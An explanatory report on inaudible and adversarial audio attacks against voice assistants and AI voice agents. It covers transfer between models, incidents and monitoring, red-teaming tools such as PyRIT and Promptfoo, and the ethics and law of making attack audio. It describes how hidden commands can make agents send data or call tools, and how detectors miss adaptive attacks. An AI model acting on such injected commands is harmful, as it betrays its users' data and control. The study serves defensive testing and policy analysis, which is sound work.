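An attacker who cannot get a product's parameters has to hope that audio made for another model will also work on the product. Abdullah and colleagues tested this under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. They used Carlini and Wagner's method to alter 98 recordings that every copy had transcribed correctly, so that they would be transcribed as one of 11 target phrases, such as "open the door" and "delete my messages".

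This produced 17,243 files that worked on the copy they were made for, and none of them worked on another copy. The target phrase did not appear among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts. The files failed even on copies trained with the same seed, which the researchers attribute to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations during training. A second attack method produced 239,968 more files, and none of those worked on another copy either.

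They also tried much easier targets. If a recogniser's best transcript of a recording is "Mary had a little lamb" and its second choice is "Mary belittled a lamb", the attacker only has to change the recording slightly to get the second. Even then, files with quiet changes transferred 6.5% of the time and files with louder changes 40%. For the third choice, the rates were 3% and 31%.

The number of files makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because they all came from the same 98 recordings and one type of recogniser. Developers also often start from an existing model instead of training a new one. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that this explained the main exception they knew of, the CommanderSong files that worked on iFLYTEK's products. If iFLYTEK had fine-tuned a version of Kaldi, its model would still have resembled the original closely enough for the attack to work on both.

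Chen and colleagues' commercial tests fit that explanation, since their audio carried over best to models they had downloaded. They say that transfer between model families is still poor. An attacker therefore gains a lot from knowing which published model a product is based on. In 2020, the survey advised defenders to concentrate on black-box attacks because outsiders rarely had the parameters of products such as Alexa. That advice applies less well to a voice agent built on a model that anyone can download.

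Cruder attacks transfer more easily. The noise-like commands that Abdullah and colleagues made in 2019 succeeded in four out of four tests on both Google's and Bing's speech services, three out of four on IBM's and two out of four on Wit.ai's. These commands exploit the way most recognisers extract features from sound, but people can hear them. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, also lists newer optimisation methods whose developers report better transfer, including one that adds random noise during the search. The zero result in the 2020 experiments is therefore good evidence about the methods tested, but it doesn't show that transfer will always fail.

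Recent experiments each test a different part of the chain:

| Experiment | How the signal was hidden | Played aloud | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Ultrasound | Yes | Complete assistants | Chosen command |
| Ling and colleagues | Near-ultrasound | Yes | Transcription service and separate models | Harmful answers |
| *Whispering Under the Eaves* | Altered speech | Yes | Complete assistants | Wrong text |
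| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | Altered speech | Yes | Speech recogniser | Wrong text |
| Chen and colleagues | Altered echoes | No | Commercial model services | Chosen response or tool call |

There is now evidence that ultrasound attacks work on complete products. No equivalent experiment with adversarial audio has played hidden commands aloud to a current assistant and counted how many it carried out. *Devil's Whisper* claimed success of this kind in 2020, but the assistants it tested have changed a great deal since then.

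Some of the conditions don't apply to an agent that fetches and processes recordings by itself. The sound never crosses a room, the agent needs no wake phrase, and there may be nobody present to hear a reply. The attacker still needs audio that works on the model and an action the application will execute without confirmation. Chen and colleagues' file-based tests are closer to real use of this kind of agent than to real use of a smart speaker.

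### Demonstrations and real incidents

A 2017 *South Park* episode set off Echo speakers in viewers' homes because all the conditions held at once. The speakers recognized the wake word despite what Kaspersky calls the characters' "peculiar pronunciation", and the commands needed no confirmation. Viewers could hear the commands, but by then their speakers had already acted. The episode is good evidence that a broadcast can trigger many devices at once, but not that a hidden command would survive the same broadcast.

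As of October 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using inaudible or adversarial audio against a real victim. One possible reason is the effort required. Kaspersky judged that secretly controlling an assistant was feasible only in laboratory conditions, because getting an ultrasonic loudspeaker close enough was difficult and hiding commands in recordings was hardly worthwhile.

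Both obstacles have since become smaller. Ning and colleagues' equipment fits in a bag and works from across a large room. One attack in the 2020 survey took 18 hours to prepare a recording. AudioHijack takes half an hour, its lead author, Meng Chen, said in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*. Criminals may still prefer phishing emails, which require no knowledge of the victim's voice model.

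The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because a victim would have trouble recognising one. In a cascade, the log would show an ordinary command. An owner who found a strange message might blame an accidental activation or a stolen password. Ning and colleagues' system could also delete call and message records and restore the assistant's volume afterwards.

Suppose there have been N successful attacks, and each has a chance q of being noticed, correctly identified and made public. The chance of no public reports is

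$$P(\text{no reports}) = (1-q)^N$$

If each attack had a one in a thousand chance of being discovered and reported, 500 attacks would produce no reports about 61% of the time. With 10,000 attacks, the chance of no reports would be less than one in 20,000. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that each discovery is independent. The public record is therefore better evidence against a mass campaign than against a small number of targeted attacks.

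Public databases don't solve this problem, and they can make a demonstration look like an attack. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news reports. Its May 2026 entry on AudioHijack, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*, labels the research an "AI Incident". The entry's AI-generated explanation describes the harm as "realized or highly plausible".

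The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* distinguishes incidents, which lead to actual harm such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to such harm. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments in controlled environments without using anyone's personal data, so by these definitions their work revealed a hazard.

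The error probably comes from how the monitor classifies events. Language models classify each event from a summary of the news coverage, then classify the individual articles, and the most common article label can override the first result. The OECD says it does not independently verify the information and that entries do not represent its official views.

News coverage can also exaggerate what researchers tested. La Nación's *Así funciona AudioHijack, capaz de tomar el control de tu IA* describes a microphone picking up the sound and passing it to a chatbot such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Siri. Chen and colleagues tested none of those three and supplied their audio as files. A count of the monitor's incidents would therefore include an experiment that harmed nobody and miss any real attack that never reached the news.

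## What testing tools generate and what they leave out

A company that runs its own voice agent can test the agent by attacking it. Suppose the agent can read calendars and send email, and a security tester wants a 20-second music clip that sounds normal to staff but makes the agent email a dummy calendar to a test address. The tester would probably start with red-teaming tools, which simulate attacks on a system to help its owner find weaknesses.

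### Four reasons for not getting the clip

The tester could end up without the clip for any of four reasons, and in each case people might loosely say that the tool declined to make it.

| Reason | What the tester finds | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | No function for hiding a command in music | Someone builds one, or the tester uses another tool |
| Stated exclusion | A written rule against making attack audio | The developer changes the rule or grants an exception |
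| Vetted access | A request for identification and a professional purpose | The provider approves the tester |
| Model refusal | A chatbot that won't help make the clip | Different wording, another model or a higher access level |

When a testing tool lacks a feature, a tester can't tell by looking at the tool whether the developers rejected the idea as dangerous, never thought of it, or decided it was too much work. If the developers state in writing what they excluded, other people can check what the exclusion covers and dispute it.

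A provider that offers vetted access already makes the capability available to some people, so a tester only has to show that they qualify. Model refusals are less predictable because a chatbot responds to each request separately. It may refuse something its developer's usage policy allows, or help with something the policy forbids.

### Tools that speak the prompt aloud

Promptfoo, an open-source testing framework now part of OpenAI, uses plugins to write malicious inputs and strategies to deliver them, according to its *Red team Configuration*. The audio strategy sends each prompt to a server that turns it into synthetic speech, then passes the sound to the target as data. According to Promptfoo's *Audio Jailbreaking*, this can show whether a model responds differently to a spoken request than to a typed one, for instance because a content filter checks only text.

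The audio strategy would turn the tester's command into speech that openly asks the agent to email the calendar. That would be a useful test of whether the agent obeys, but anyone listening would understand the request. Promptfoo's description of the strategy doesn't offer ultrasonic or adversarial audio, but it doesn't rule it out either, so this is a missing feature. Promptfoo also advertises tests in which a voice model receives and produces sound directly, but that describes how the test reaches the model, not whether a person would notice it.

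The audio module of garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, has a single probe. It tries to jailbreak a model with spoken instructions and a text message telling the model to follow the audio exactly. The scanner then looks for signs that the model failed to refuse. That would be a poor way to score the calendar attack, which asks for nothing a model would normally refuse. The probe is off by default, but users can turn it on.

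Other tools alter speech in ways that people can hear. LangWatch's *Audio Effects* lists café and street noise, telephone quality, static and several voices at once, and Dreadnode's *Multimodal Red Teaming* mentions stretching a recording in time. These effects help a tester check whether an agent still works on a bad line or in a busy room, but they don't conceal a command.

### PyRIT and the 20,000 Hz shift

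PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming framework, can turn text into speech and speech into text. According to Microsoft's *Converters*, it also has five converters that alter an existing recording by adding an echo or white noise, or by changing the speed, volume or frequency.

Even with ordinary speech, transcription errors can distort a test. In an example from Microsoft's *Audio Converters*, PyRIT turns a question about making meth into speech and back into text, and "meth" becomes "math". If a voice agent misheard the recording in the same way and gave a harmless answer, the tester might wrongly conclude that its safety training had worked. Testers should therefore check what the agent heard before scoring its response.

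Two of PyRIT's converters resemble published attacks but work differently. One adds an echo, which is a single delayed copy of the sound, whichever model the tester is using. AudioHijack also alters a recording's echoes, but it searches for echoes that push a particular model towards a chosen reply. The other converter adds white noise, which Microsoft sets by default at 2% of the largest value a file can hold, or about 34 dB below it. That is roughly as faint as the changes Carlini and Wagner made to fool DeepSpeech, but the noise is random, so it doesn't steer a recogniser towards any particular phrase.

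The frequency converter looks most like a hidden audio attack. Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_converter.AudioFrequencyConverter* describes a default shift of 20,000 Hz, intended to move a recording above human hearing. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.prompt_converter.audio_frequency_converter* shows that the converter multiplies the recording, m, by a 20,000 Hz tone:

$$s(t) = m(t)\cos(2\pi \cdot 20{,}000\,t)$$

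Each frequency in the voice becomes two, one on either side of 20,000 Hz. A 400 Hz tone, for example, becomes tones at 19,600 and 20,400 Hz.

If the tester sends the file straight to an online interface, the voice stays at these high frequencies because no microphone brings it back down. Software further along may then remove it. IBM's *Audio Format Specifications* gives a rate of 16,000 samples a second for the audio streams in its voice-agent tests, which can't represent anything above 8,000 Hz. When software converts a file from 44,100 samples a second to that rate, it should first filter out everything above 8,000 Hz, so the agent would receive near silence.

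The result is different if the recording already has 16,000 samples a second, because PyRIT keeps the file's original rate. Between one sample and the next, a 20,000 Hz tone completes one and a quarter cycles, while a 4,000 Hz tone completes a quarter of a cycle. Both tones are therefore at the same point in their cycle at every sample, so the recorded values are identical. As a result, the converter centres the voice on 4,000 Hz instead of 20,000 Hz. The 400 Hz tone moves to 3,600 and 4,400 Hz, where people can easily hear it. Speech converted this way would sound scrambled but still be audible.

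Playing the shifted file through an ultrasonic loudspeaker wouldn't reproduce DolphinAttack either, because its signal has a different form. Under the same simple model of a microphone, squaring PyRIT's signal and filtering out the high frequencies leaves

$$\frac{B}{2}\,m^2$$

DolphinAttack also produces this residue, but here the command itself is missing. A 400 Hz tone would come back at 800 Hz, and speech would be badly distorted.

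The converter does test how an application handles strange input. The application might reject the file, treat it as silence or respond to a request that nobody made. Microsoft claims no more than this, and says the converter is meant to probe audio systems "with heightened frequencies". But a tester could read more into the result. If the agent acts on none of 100 shifted commands, the phone it runs on could still be highly vulnerable to ultrasound, because the test never involved the phone's microphone.

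PyRIT tests how the language model responds to an attack. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) explains that PyRIT has no built-in support for running agents, executing tools or checking that a system enforces its permissions. To find out whether the agent had emailed the calendar outside the company, the tester would have to connect PyRIT to the agent and monitor the email tool separately.

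### Tools that supply adversarial audio

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, generates adversarial audio. Its *art.attacks.evasion* module includes Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech recognisers and two versions of the later attack by Qin and colleagues, which hides its changes to a recording under louder sounds. The user supplies a trained recogniser, a recording and the text that the attack should make the recogniser produce.

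Whether this would give the tester the music clip depends on the agent's design. If the agent is a cascade and the tester has the recogniser's parameters, the attack could aim for a transcript asking the agent to email the calendar. The tester would still need to adapt the attack to that recogniser, since one of the two masking versions supports only DeepSpeech. If the agent uses an audio-language model, these attacks are unsuitable because they search for audio that produces a chosen transcript, not a chosen reply or tool call.

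Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* reports how attacks of this kind performed on Deep Speech 2, an older recogniser. In the test of a targeted masking attack on 320 recordings, the word error rate fell from 63% to 11% when the search ran four times as long. Because the attack was trying to produce a specific phrase, the drop probably means that the transcripts were getting closer to that phrase, though a falling error rate would normally be bad for an attacker.

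Armory was also used to test a defence, which made the recogniser worse both on ordinary speech and under attack. Without the defence, an untargeted attack called Kenansville, designed only to cause errors, raised the error rate from 10% to 27% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. With the defence, the error rate was 13% on ordinary speech and 36% under attack. These figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show what a tester can learn by running real attacks, since a test with plain speech would have revealed only the three-point loss on ordinary recordings.

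The security company Palo Alto Networks sells a red-teaming service called Prisma AIRS that sends audio clips to voice agents. According to its *Scan Modalities*, adversarial clips can carry "inaudible commands layered over noise or music", which sounds much like what the tester requested. The company doesn't explain there how it makes the clips or which models they work on. According to its *New Features* (2025), one type of scan draws on a curated, proprietary library.

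Prisma AIRS delivers its clips as MP3 and WAV files, so they can't test ultrasonic injection unless someone plays them to a microphone. They could contain adversarial audio, but such a clip may not work on a model its makers didn't have access to. If an agent ignored the clips, the tester would need to know which models those clips had worked against before treating the result as reassuring.

| Tool | What the tester would get |
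|---|---|
| Promptfoo | The command in an ordinary synthetic voice |
| garak | A spoken jailbreak test, not the calendar command |
| PyRIT | The spoken command, with optional noise, echo or changes in speed, volume and frequency |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Potentially a hidden command, if the tester has a compatible recogniser |
| Prisma AIRS | Ready-made clips, made by a method the company does not describe |

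### Written rules and vetted access

None of these descriptions explicitly rules out generating ultrasonic or adversarial audio. Another developer may have published a rule against this, but there seems to be no well-known example as of October 2026. A general ban on attacking other people's systems could cover hidden audio without mentioning it.

The missing features are therefore weak evidence of what developers think of attack audio, since the reasons could just as well be technical. A white-box attack needs the model's parameters, which a tester often lacks when the model is available only through an online service. An ultrasonic test needs a loudspeaker and a microphone, which a software package can't supply. The developers don't say in these descriptions whether such difficulties influenced them.

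OpenAI's *Red teaming* requires users of its red-teaming service to submit only code or other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test, whatever technique they use. Testers could submit their own agent, although they might need separate permission for any parts belonging to other companies. They could not submit a competitor's agent without authorisation, even for a test that used only typed prompts. For open-source red teaming, OpenAI directs people to Promptfoo.

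OpenAI also restricts some security capabilities according to who is asking. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for people doing defensive work. Tarre reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) that the company began expanding the pilot in April from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued that because both attackers and defenders can use security tools, access should depend partly on the user's identity.

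The highest access levels included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model OpenAI had adapted for defensive security. It refuses fewer legitimate security requests than the standard GPT-5.4, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI also gave it the ability to analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI's Daybreak programme similarly gives vetted companies and security workers access to its most capable models for dual-use work. Applicants provide extra identification and explain their professional purpose. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

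The tester could apply to such a programme and then ask a model to help make the music clip. It is unclear whether this work would qualify, since OpenAI's examples involve software vulnerabilities and compiled programs, not audio. Even if the tester were approved, the model might still refuse, because approval only makes refusals less likely.

The tester could put the same request to both models several times, because a chatbot's answers can vary. If the standard model usually refused and the cyber model usually helped, vetting would explain the difference. If both refused, the reason could be either the hidden audio or the fact that the request involves sending out a calendar. The tester could then ask for a clip that makes the agent announce the time instead. If the models still refused, the hidden audio would be the more likely reason.

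## The grounds for declining to generate attack audio, and the replies

The reasons researchers give for holding back their own code suggest an argument against letting testing tools make attack audio. It has five premises:

1. Working attack audio is itself a weapon, and anyone with a copy can reuse it.
2. Sound cannot be confined to a target whose owner has agreed to the test.
3. A tool cannot check that its user has permission to attack the target.
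4. A packaged generator lowers the skill an attacker needs, even when the method is public.
5. An agent's owner can learn most of what they need to know without attack audio.

A rough way to weigh these premises is to estimate what happens when a developer adds a generator to a tool:

$$\text{net benefit} = D\,b - A\,u\,h$$

D is the number of defenders who use the generator, and b is how much more each gains from it than from other tests. A is the number of would-be attackers who obtain it, u is the chance that one of them succeeds only because of it, and h is the harm from each such success. Reusable clips and stray sound raise h, weak checks on users raise A, easier attacks raise u, and good substitutes lower b. Nobody has measured these quantities for hidden audio, but the formula shows what the two sides disagree about.

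### A clip that anyone can copy

A working clip leaves an attacker much less work than a written description of the flaw, because the attacker only has to get the clip to the right model. Audio made with AudioHijack is suited to reuse because Chen and colleagues designed it to work whatever the user asks. Its success rate hardly changed with the length of the user's request, apart from a slight drop above 100 tokens. On Voxtral-Mini, the attack still succeeded at least 64% of the time when the researchers prepared the audio with only 20 sample requests.

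But a finished clip can trigger only the action its maker chose. Chen and colleagues tested with placeholder web and email addresses, and they note that an attacker could substitute real ones. To change the address in a finished clip, the attacker would have to run the search again, because the sound is tuned to produce a reply that includes the address. If someone stole a tester's clip for emailing a calendar to a test address, using it on other people's assistants would send their calendars to the tester.

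A generator is more dangerous than a single clip because it can make a clip for any address. The difference is even greater for ultrasonic injection, which needs no search for each new command, so a program that hides one spoken sentence can hide any other.

An update to the target model could also disable an attacker's clip. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that updates to commercial models may prevent others from reproducing their results. A company that downloads a model and never replaces it does not get this protection.

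The best reply to this premise is that testing tools already produce reusable attacks in text. They write thousands of jailbreaks and malicious instructions, and an attacker can hide text from people too, for example in white on a white web page. If a developer is willing to supply such text, it is hard to see why a sound file should be different in principle.

In practice, defenders can find hidden text more easily than hidden audio. A program can extract every word on a page whatever its colour, while the best audio detector that Chen and colleagues built missed 31% of attacks once the attacker knew about it. This gives a developer some reason to be more careful with audio. It is a good reason to withhold a general attack generator, but only weakly supports withholding a clip that makes an agent announce the time.

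### Sound that reaches other people's devices

A tester can choose the address that receives a malicious web request, but a sound reaches every microphone within range. If a hidden command worked up to four metres away in all directions, it would cover about 50 square metres, or five desks in an office with ten square metres per desk. With one phone per desk, a test meant for one phone could also reach four others whose owners had not agreed to it. Ordinary speakers can play near-ultrasonic commands, so this could happen with equipment already in the room.

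*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Kim, Dingeto and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical, much larger version of the same problem, in which hidden audio in a viral video makes millions of smart devices produce harmful content or take harmful actions. The paper's experiments give this scenario only limited support. Altering a recording of a harmless question made three audio-language models give harmful answers 86% of the time on average, but the researchers had white-box access to all three models and did not report a test in which a video played near someone else's device.

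The alterations may not have been well hidden, either. At the quietest setting, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 7 dB, so the added sound had about a fifth of the power of the recording. Kim and colleagues asked listeners whether each clip sounded like the original sentence, and a listener could answer "yes" while still hearing a lot of noise.

Adversarial audio is also less likely than ultrasound to affect bystanders' devices, because it is tuned to one model and often fails on others. Nearby phones might well run the same assistant, though, and then one clip could affect them all.

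Exposure to the sound itself is a separate concern. Ling and colleagues considered whether their near-ultrasound could harm animals. They measured about 70 dB at one metre and cited international guidelines for the view that airborne ultrasound below 100 dB has no detectable effect on mammals. That reading looks too generous for the frequencies they used. In 1984, an international radiation protection body published interim guidelines that set a public limit of 100 dB for higher frequencies but only 70 dB for the band around 20 kHz, so their signal was close to the limit. The limits were also written for people, and dogs and cats can hear these frequencies.

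Experiments on people are fairly reassuring. In a 2018 double-blind experiment, Fletcher and colleagues exposed volunteers to an inaudible 20 kHz tone for 20 minutes, typically at 84 dB. They found no evidence that the tone caused symptoms, although expecting ultrasound had a small effect. In a companion experiment, very high-pitched sounds that volunteers could hear made some of them uncomfortable. A short test at 70 dB is therefore unlikely to injure anyone, but it could annoy a child or a pet. A tester who turned up the power to gain range could not rely on these results.

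Someone who wants a generator can answer that generating attack audio is different from playing it. A tester can pass the file straight to the agent, so no sound enters the room. If the tester does play ultrasound, closing the door and window blocks most of it, and a small soundproof box would block more.

This reply mostly succeeds. The risk to bystanders is a good reason for rules about where people play attack audio, but a weak reason not to generate files for tests that never use a loudspeaker. The files still need some care, because if a tester leaves an attack clip in a shared folder of meeting recordings, another agent may process it months later, when nobody remembers what it is.

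### Checking who is asking

A program running on someone's laptop cannot check whether the phone on the desk belongs to them. It can require the user to tick a box confirming ownership, but a dishonest user will tick it. Even a signed letter of permission would not help much, since the program cannot verify who signed it.

The obvious objection is that almost no security tool can verify who is using it. Password crackers and network scanners can't, yet professionals rely on both. If a lack of verification were enough to rule out a tool, today's security testing would hardly exist.

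An online service can do more than a downloaded program to check that the tester controls the agent. It could give the tester a random code to place in the agent's settings, then confirm that the agent can read it back. Website owners already prove that they control a domain in a similar way. The check would not show that the company supplying the model had agreed to an attack on it.

The service could also limit what its clips do. Because the action is built into adversarial audio, the service could refuse to make a clip that sends data anywhere except an address the tester has proved they control. If the clip leaked, it could still make an agent disclose a calendar, but the data would go to a known person. This limit would be much less effective in open-source software, since a user could delete the check.

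Vetting people instead of targets can keep out honest testers who work alone or for small companies, and an approved user can still pass a clip on. The third premise therefore holds for software that people download and run themselves, but for a hosted service it describes an engineering problem with partial solutions.

### Skill, public code and upkeep

Many people who would misuse a packaged generator of attack audio could not implement the attack from a research paper. They would have to get a current model running, calculate how each change to the sound affects its reply, and work out why their first attempts fail. The generator would do all this for them.

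Computing power is a smaller obstacle. AudioHijack's preparation time rose from half an hour to only 107 minutes for a ten-minute clip, using two graphics processors. Each full run of Kim and colleagues' experiment took 15 to 20 hours on a more powerful processor. If renting that processor cost $3 an hour, a run would cost $45 to $60, which a criminal who could use the software could easily afford.

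The opposing case is that attackers already have the software. Chen et al. and Kim et al. have published their code, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has included attacks on speech recognisers for years. AI coding tools probably also make it easier to turn a paper into a working program. On this view, leaving attack generation out of a testing tool inconveniences defenders, who want reliable, supported software, while attackers make do with research code.

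This is a strong objection, and it shows that u is smaller than it first appears, but not that u is zero. Researchers often stop maintaining a paper's code soon after they produce the results. The program may then need an old version of a model or a library, and someone has to adapt it when a new model comes out. The developers of a commercial tool would do that work for every user, including the dishonest ones. Most of the extra help to attackers would come from this upkeep, since the method is already public.

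A generator for DeepSpeech would therefore give attackers almost nothing new, but one that its developers updated for each new audio-language model could help them a good deal. The low number of known attacks is little help in estimating how much, because criminals may lack the skill or may have no interest in hidden audio.

### What an agent's owner needs to find out

The owner of a voice agent usually cannot retrain the model or redesign the phone's microphone, but they can decide which tools the agent may use, which data it can read and which actions need confirmation. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of carrying out a command it has received, and asking the user before sending any email reduces that to 2%. Even if every hidden command arrived intact, only 2% would succeed. The owner can assume that every hidden command arrives, and test whether the agent carries it out by giving it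 the command openly.

Defenders who want real attacks can object that this reasoning assumes an agent treats a command the same way however it arrives. AudioHijack gives a reason to doubt that. Its altered sound pushes the model directly towards a particular reply, and a warning in the prompt did little to stop it. The same warning might work well against a plainly spoken command, so an owner who tested only with plain speech could wrongly conclude that the warning had solved the problem.

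The objection applies to safeguards that depend on the model's judgement, such as its warnings, refusals and questions, but not to a confirmation step or permission check in the surrounding application, because the sound cannot change how that code runs. The premise therefore holds for an owner who puts the important safeguards in the application, but not for one who relies on the model. It also fails for companies that build microphones, speech recognisers or detectors, because their products have to handle the signal itself.

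The balance of benefit and harm depends heavily on how much of a generator's value other tests already provide. Suppose 1,000 defenders would each gain £500 from a generator, while 20 attackers would each have a 10% chance of using it to cause £100,000 of harm. The benefit is £500,000 and the expected harm is £200,000, so the developer should add it. If other tests already provide 80% of the value, the benefit falls to £100,000 and the developer should leave it out. The figures are invented, but they show that a developer can accept that most users are honest and still decide against a generator.

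### Secrecy and exploit frameworks

Critics of secrecy also argue that it protects vendors more than users. A company can dismiss a flaw that outsiders cannot demonstrate, and its customers keep using the product unaware of the risk. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that system owners routinely ask for proof of a flaw before they act on it. Microsoft's response to AudioHijack left much of the protection to developers, who would find it hard to check their own applications without a working attack.

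The history of ultrasonic injection supports part of this argument. Researchers have demonstrated these attacks publicly since 2017, so vendors had little excuse for not knowing about them. But the attacks still work on much newer phones, which shows that publicity does not reliably produce a fix, at least when the fix requires new hardware. A researcher can also prove a flaw to a vendor by sending a clip privately, without giving everyone a generator. Chen and colleagues did this when they submitted examples of their attack to Mistral and Microsoft.

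The closest precedent for a public generator is Metasploit, an open-source framework that contains ready-made attacks on known software flaws. Security testers have used it for more than 20 years, and courses teach it. Its acceptance is good evidence that a responsible developer can sometimes distribute working attacks.

A typical Metasploit module exploits a flaw for which the vendor has already released a patch, so a tester can show a client what will happen if they do not install it. Hidden audio attacks have no equivalent fix, because microphones already in use cannot be patched and no known update makes an audio-language model immune to adversarial audio. Publishing an attack puts pressure on people who can respond to it, but most people can do little about hidden audio beyond restricting what their agents are allowed to do. The Metasploit precedent therefore supports including attacks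 that have a remedy more strongly than it supports including these.

### Laws on making and supplying attack tools

Lawmakers have faced the same problem with hacking tools in general, and most have made the offence depend on intent. None of the four laws below mentions audio.

| Law | When making or supplying a tool is a crime | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | The tool is designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, and the person intends that someone will use it for that | In force since 2004, through each country's own law |
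| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | The person intends criminal use or, when supplying it, believes such use is likely | In force, with reform of the Act planned |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | The program's purpose is to commit certain computer crimes, and the person is preparing one | In force since 2007 |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No general offence of making tools, but helping someone commit a computer crime can be one | In force, with a policy since 2022 against charging good-faith research |

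Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, covers people who act "without right" and exempts tools meant for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system. A company that makes attack audio to test its own agent is therefore well outside the article. Countries may also opt out of most of it.

The British offence is broader. Under the official text, *Computer misuse offences*, a person who makes a tool is guilty only if they intend it to be used in an offence, such as gaining unauthorised access to a computer, but a person who supplies one is guilty if they believe it is likely to be used that way. The section now also covers obtaining a tool with the intention of using it for a crime. An older version, reproduced in UNODC's *3A Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*, covered obtaining a tool only if the person planned to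 have it supplied to others.

Whether an audio clip counts as a tool may depend on which law applies. Section 3A refers to an "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form. A sound file is data, so a finished clip could count as an article, as could a generator. The German law refers to passwords, security codes and computer programs. A generator is plainly a program, but it is less clear that a recording is one.

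The word "likely" in the British law is difficult for a developer who publishes a generator, because the developer may hope that everyone uses it lawfully and still believe that some downloaders will not. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool is widely available and has legitimate uses, which would help the maker of a general testing product. Someone who sent the same program to a forum where members were discussing how to break into phones would be in a much worse position.

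Germany's law caused similar worries when it was new, because many security programs can be used for either attack or defense. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court eased them by ruling that a program suitable for crime falls under the law only if its maker developed or altered it for that purpose, and the purpose shows objectively, for example in the program's design or advertising. In November 2024 the Justice Ministry proposed a separate exemption for good-faith researchers who gain access to other people's systems. The governing coalition collapsed that month, before parliament had passed the proposal.

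In the United States, prosecutors would usually need to show that someone gained unauthorised access or caused damage, or that the supplier conspired with or helped the person who did. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must test, investigate or correct a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that type of product or its users safer. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing, and the department can change it without Congress's approval.

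Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) reports that CyberUp, a group campaigning to reform the British law, counts Germany and the United States among countries that protect security professionals. That is broadly fair, but a promise not to prosecute is weaker than a defence someone can rely on in court.

CyberUp wants such a defence in Britain for people who act in good faith and take reasonable steps to limit the risks, provided the benefits of their activity outweigh the harms. Portugal has already changed its law along these lines. Researchers there may look for flaws without explicit permission if they avoid causing harm, report what they find immediately and delete any data within ten days of a fix. A test that used a dummy calendar in a closed room would easily meet those conditions, but broadcasting a hidden command to see which phones responded would not.

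### Reform in Britain and the worry about prosecution

The British government has promised to reform the Computer Misuse Act, but the changes may not affect people who make tools. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis said that people who responsibly find and report flaws would get a statutory defence, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* records a later debate among Members of Parliament on a proposal to review such a defence. The proposal covered section 1, the offence of unauthorised access, but not section 3A. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that in May 2026 the government announced it would include reform in a wider security law.

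Unnamed people briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems. A researcher would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they could not confirm that it was real. They would also have to be British, hold a particular accreditation and carry out the test in person. About 300 people have that accreditation, or 0.4% of those working in the sector. The government says it is still refining the proposal, so the final version may be broader.

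These reported plans would not help the developer of an attack-audio generator. They would not help much with testing someone else's voice agent, since playing it a hidden command is not scanning. They do not address whether a test run by an AI system would count as one done in person. An owner testing their own agent needs no new defence, because the access is authorised.

Fear of prosecution can still discourage lawful work. One group told the UK Parliament that 71% of threat-intelligence researchers in its 2023 survey worried about breaching the Act by accident. Security consultant Simon Whittaker told Computer Weekly that police came to his door after someone wrongly connected his research with the 2017 WannaCry attack. These examples mostly concern access to other people's computers, so they are weak evidence about the risk of making tools, but they help explain why a developer's lawyers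 might prefer to leave out a feature that is probably legal.

### What research ethics asks for

Researchers who publish attacks also follow professional norms that are stricter than the criminal law in some respects. The best-known statement of these norms is the *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts principles from medical and behavioural research to computer security. Under these principles, researchers should respect the people their work affects, weigh benefits against harms, distribute both fairly, and act lawfully and in the public interest.

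The first of these principles matters for sound because the report counts people as affected if a study touches their devices or data, even if they never signed up for it. Ling and colleagues told participants in their listening test about the risks and let them withdraw at any time. Someone whose phone picked up a test signal through an open door would have had no such choice.

Conferences turn these principles into requirements for authors. USENIX Security, where Ling and colleagues published, expects a discussion of ethics and asks authors to share the materials behind their results. Its 2026 policy allows limited omissions to prevent harm. Recent calls for papers from the IEEE symposium, where Chen and colleagues presented their work, have described giving vendors 45 to 90 days' notice before publication as consistent with researchers' ethical duties.

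In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, the vendor prepares a fix, and both publish after an agreed period. This works well for an online service, which a company can update in a day. But 90 days is far too short to replace a microphone, and waiting until every affected phone is out of use could take a decade. Published model parameters cause a similar problem because the company cannot recall downloaded copies.

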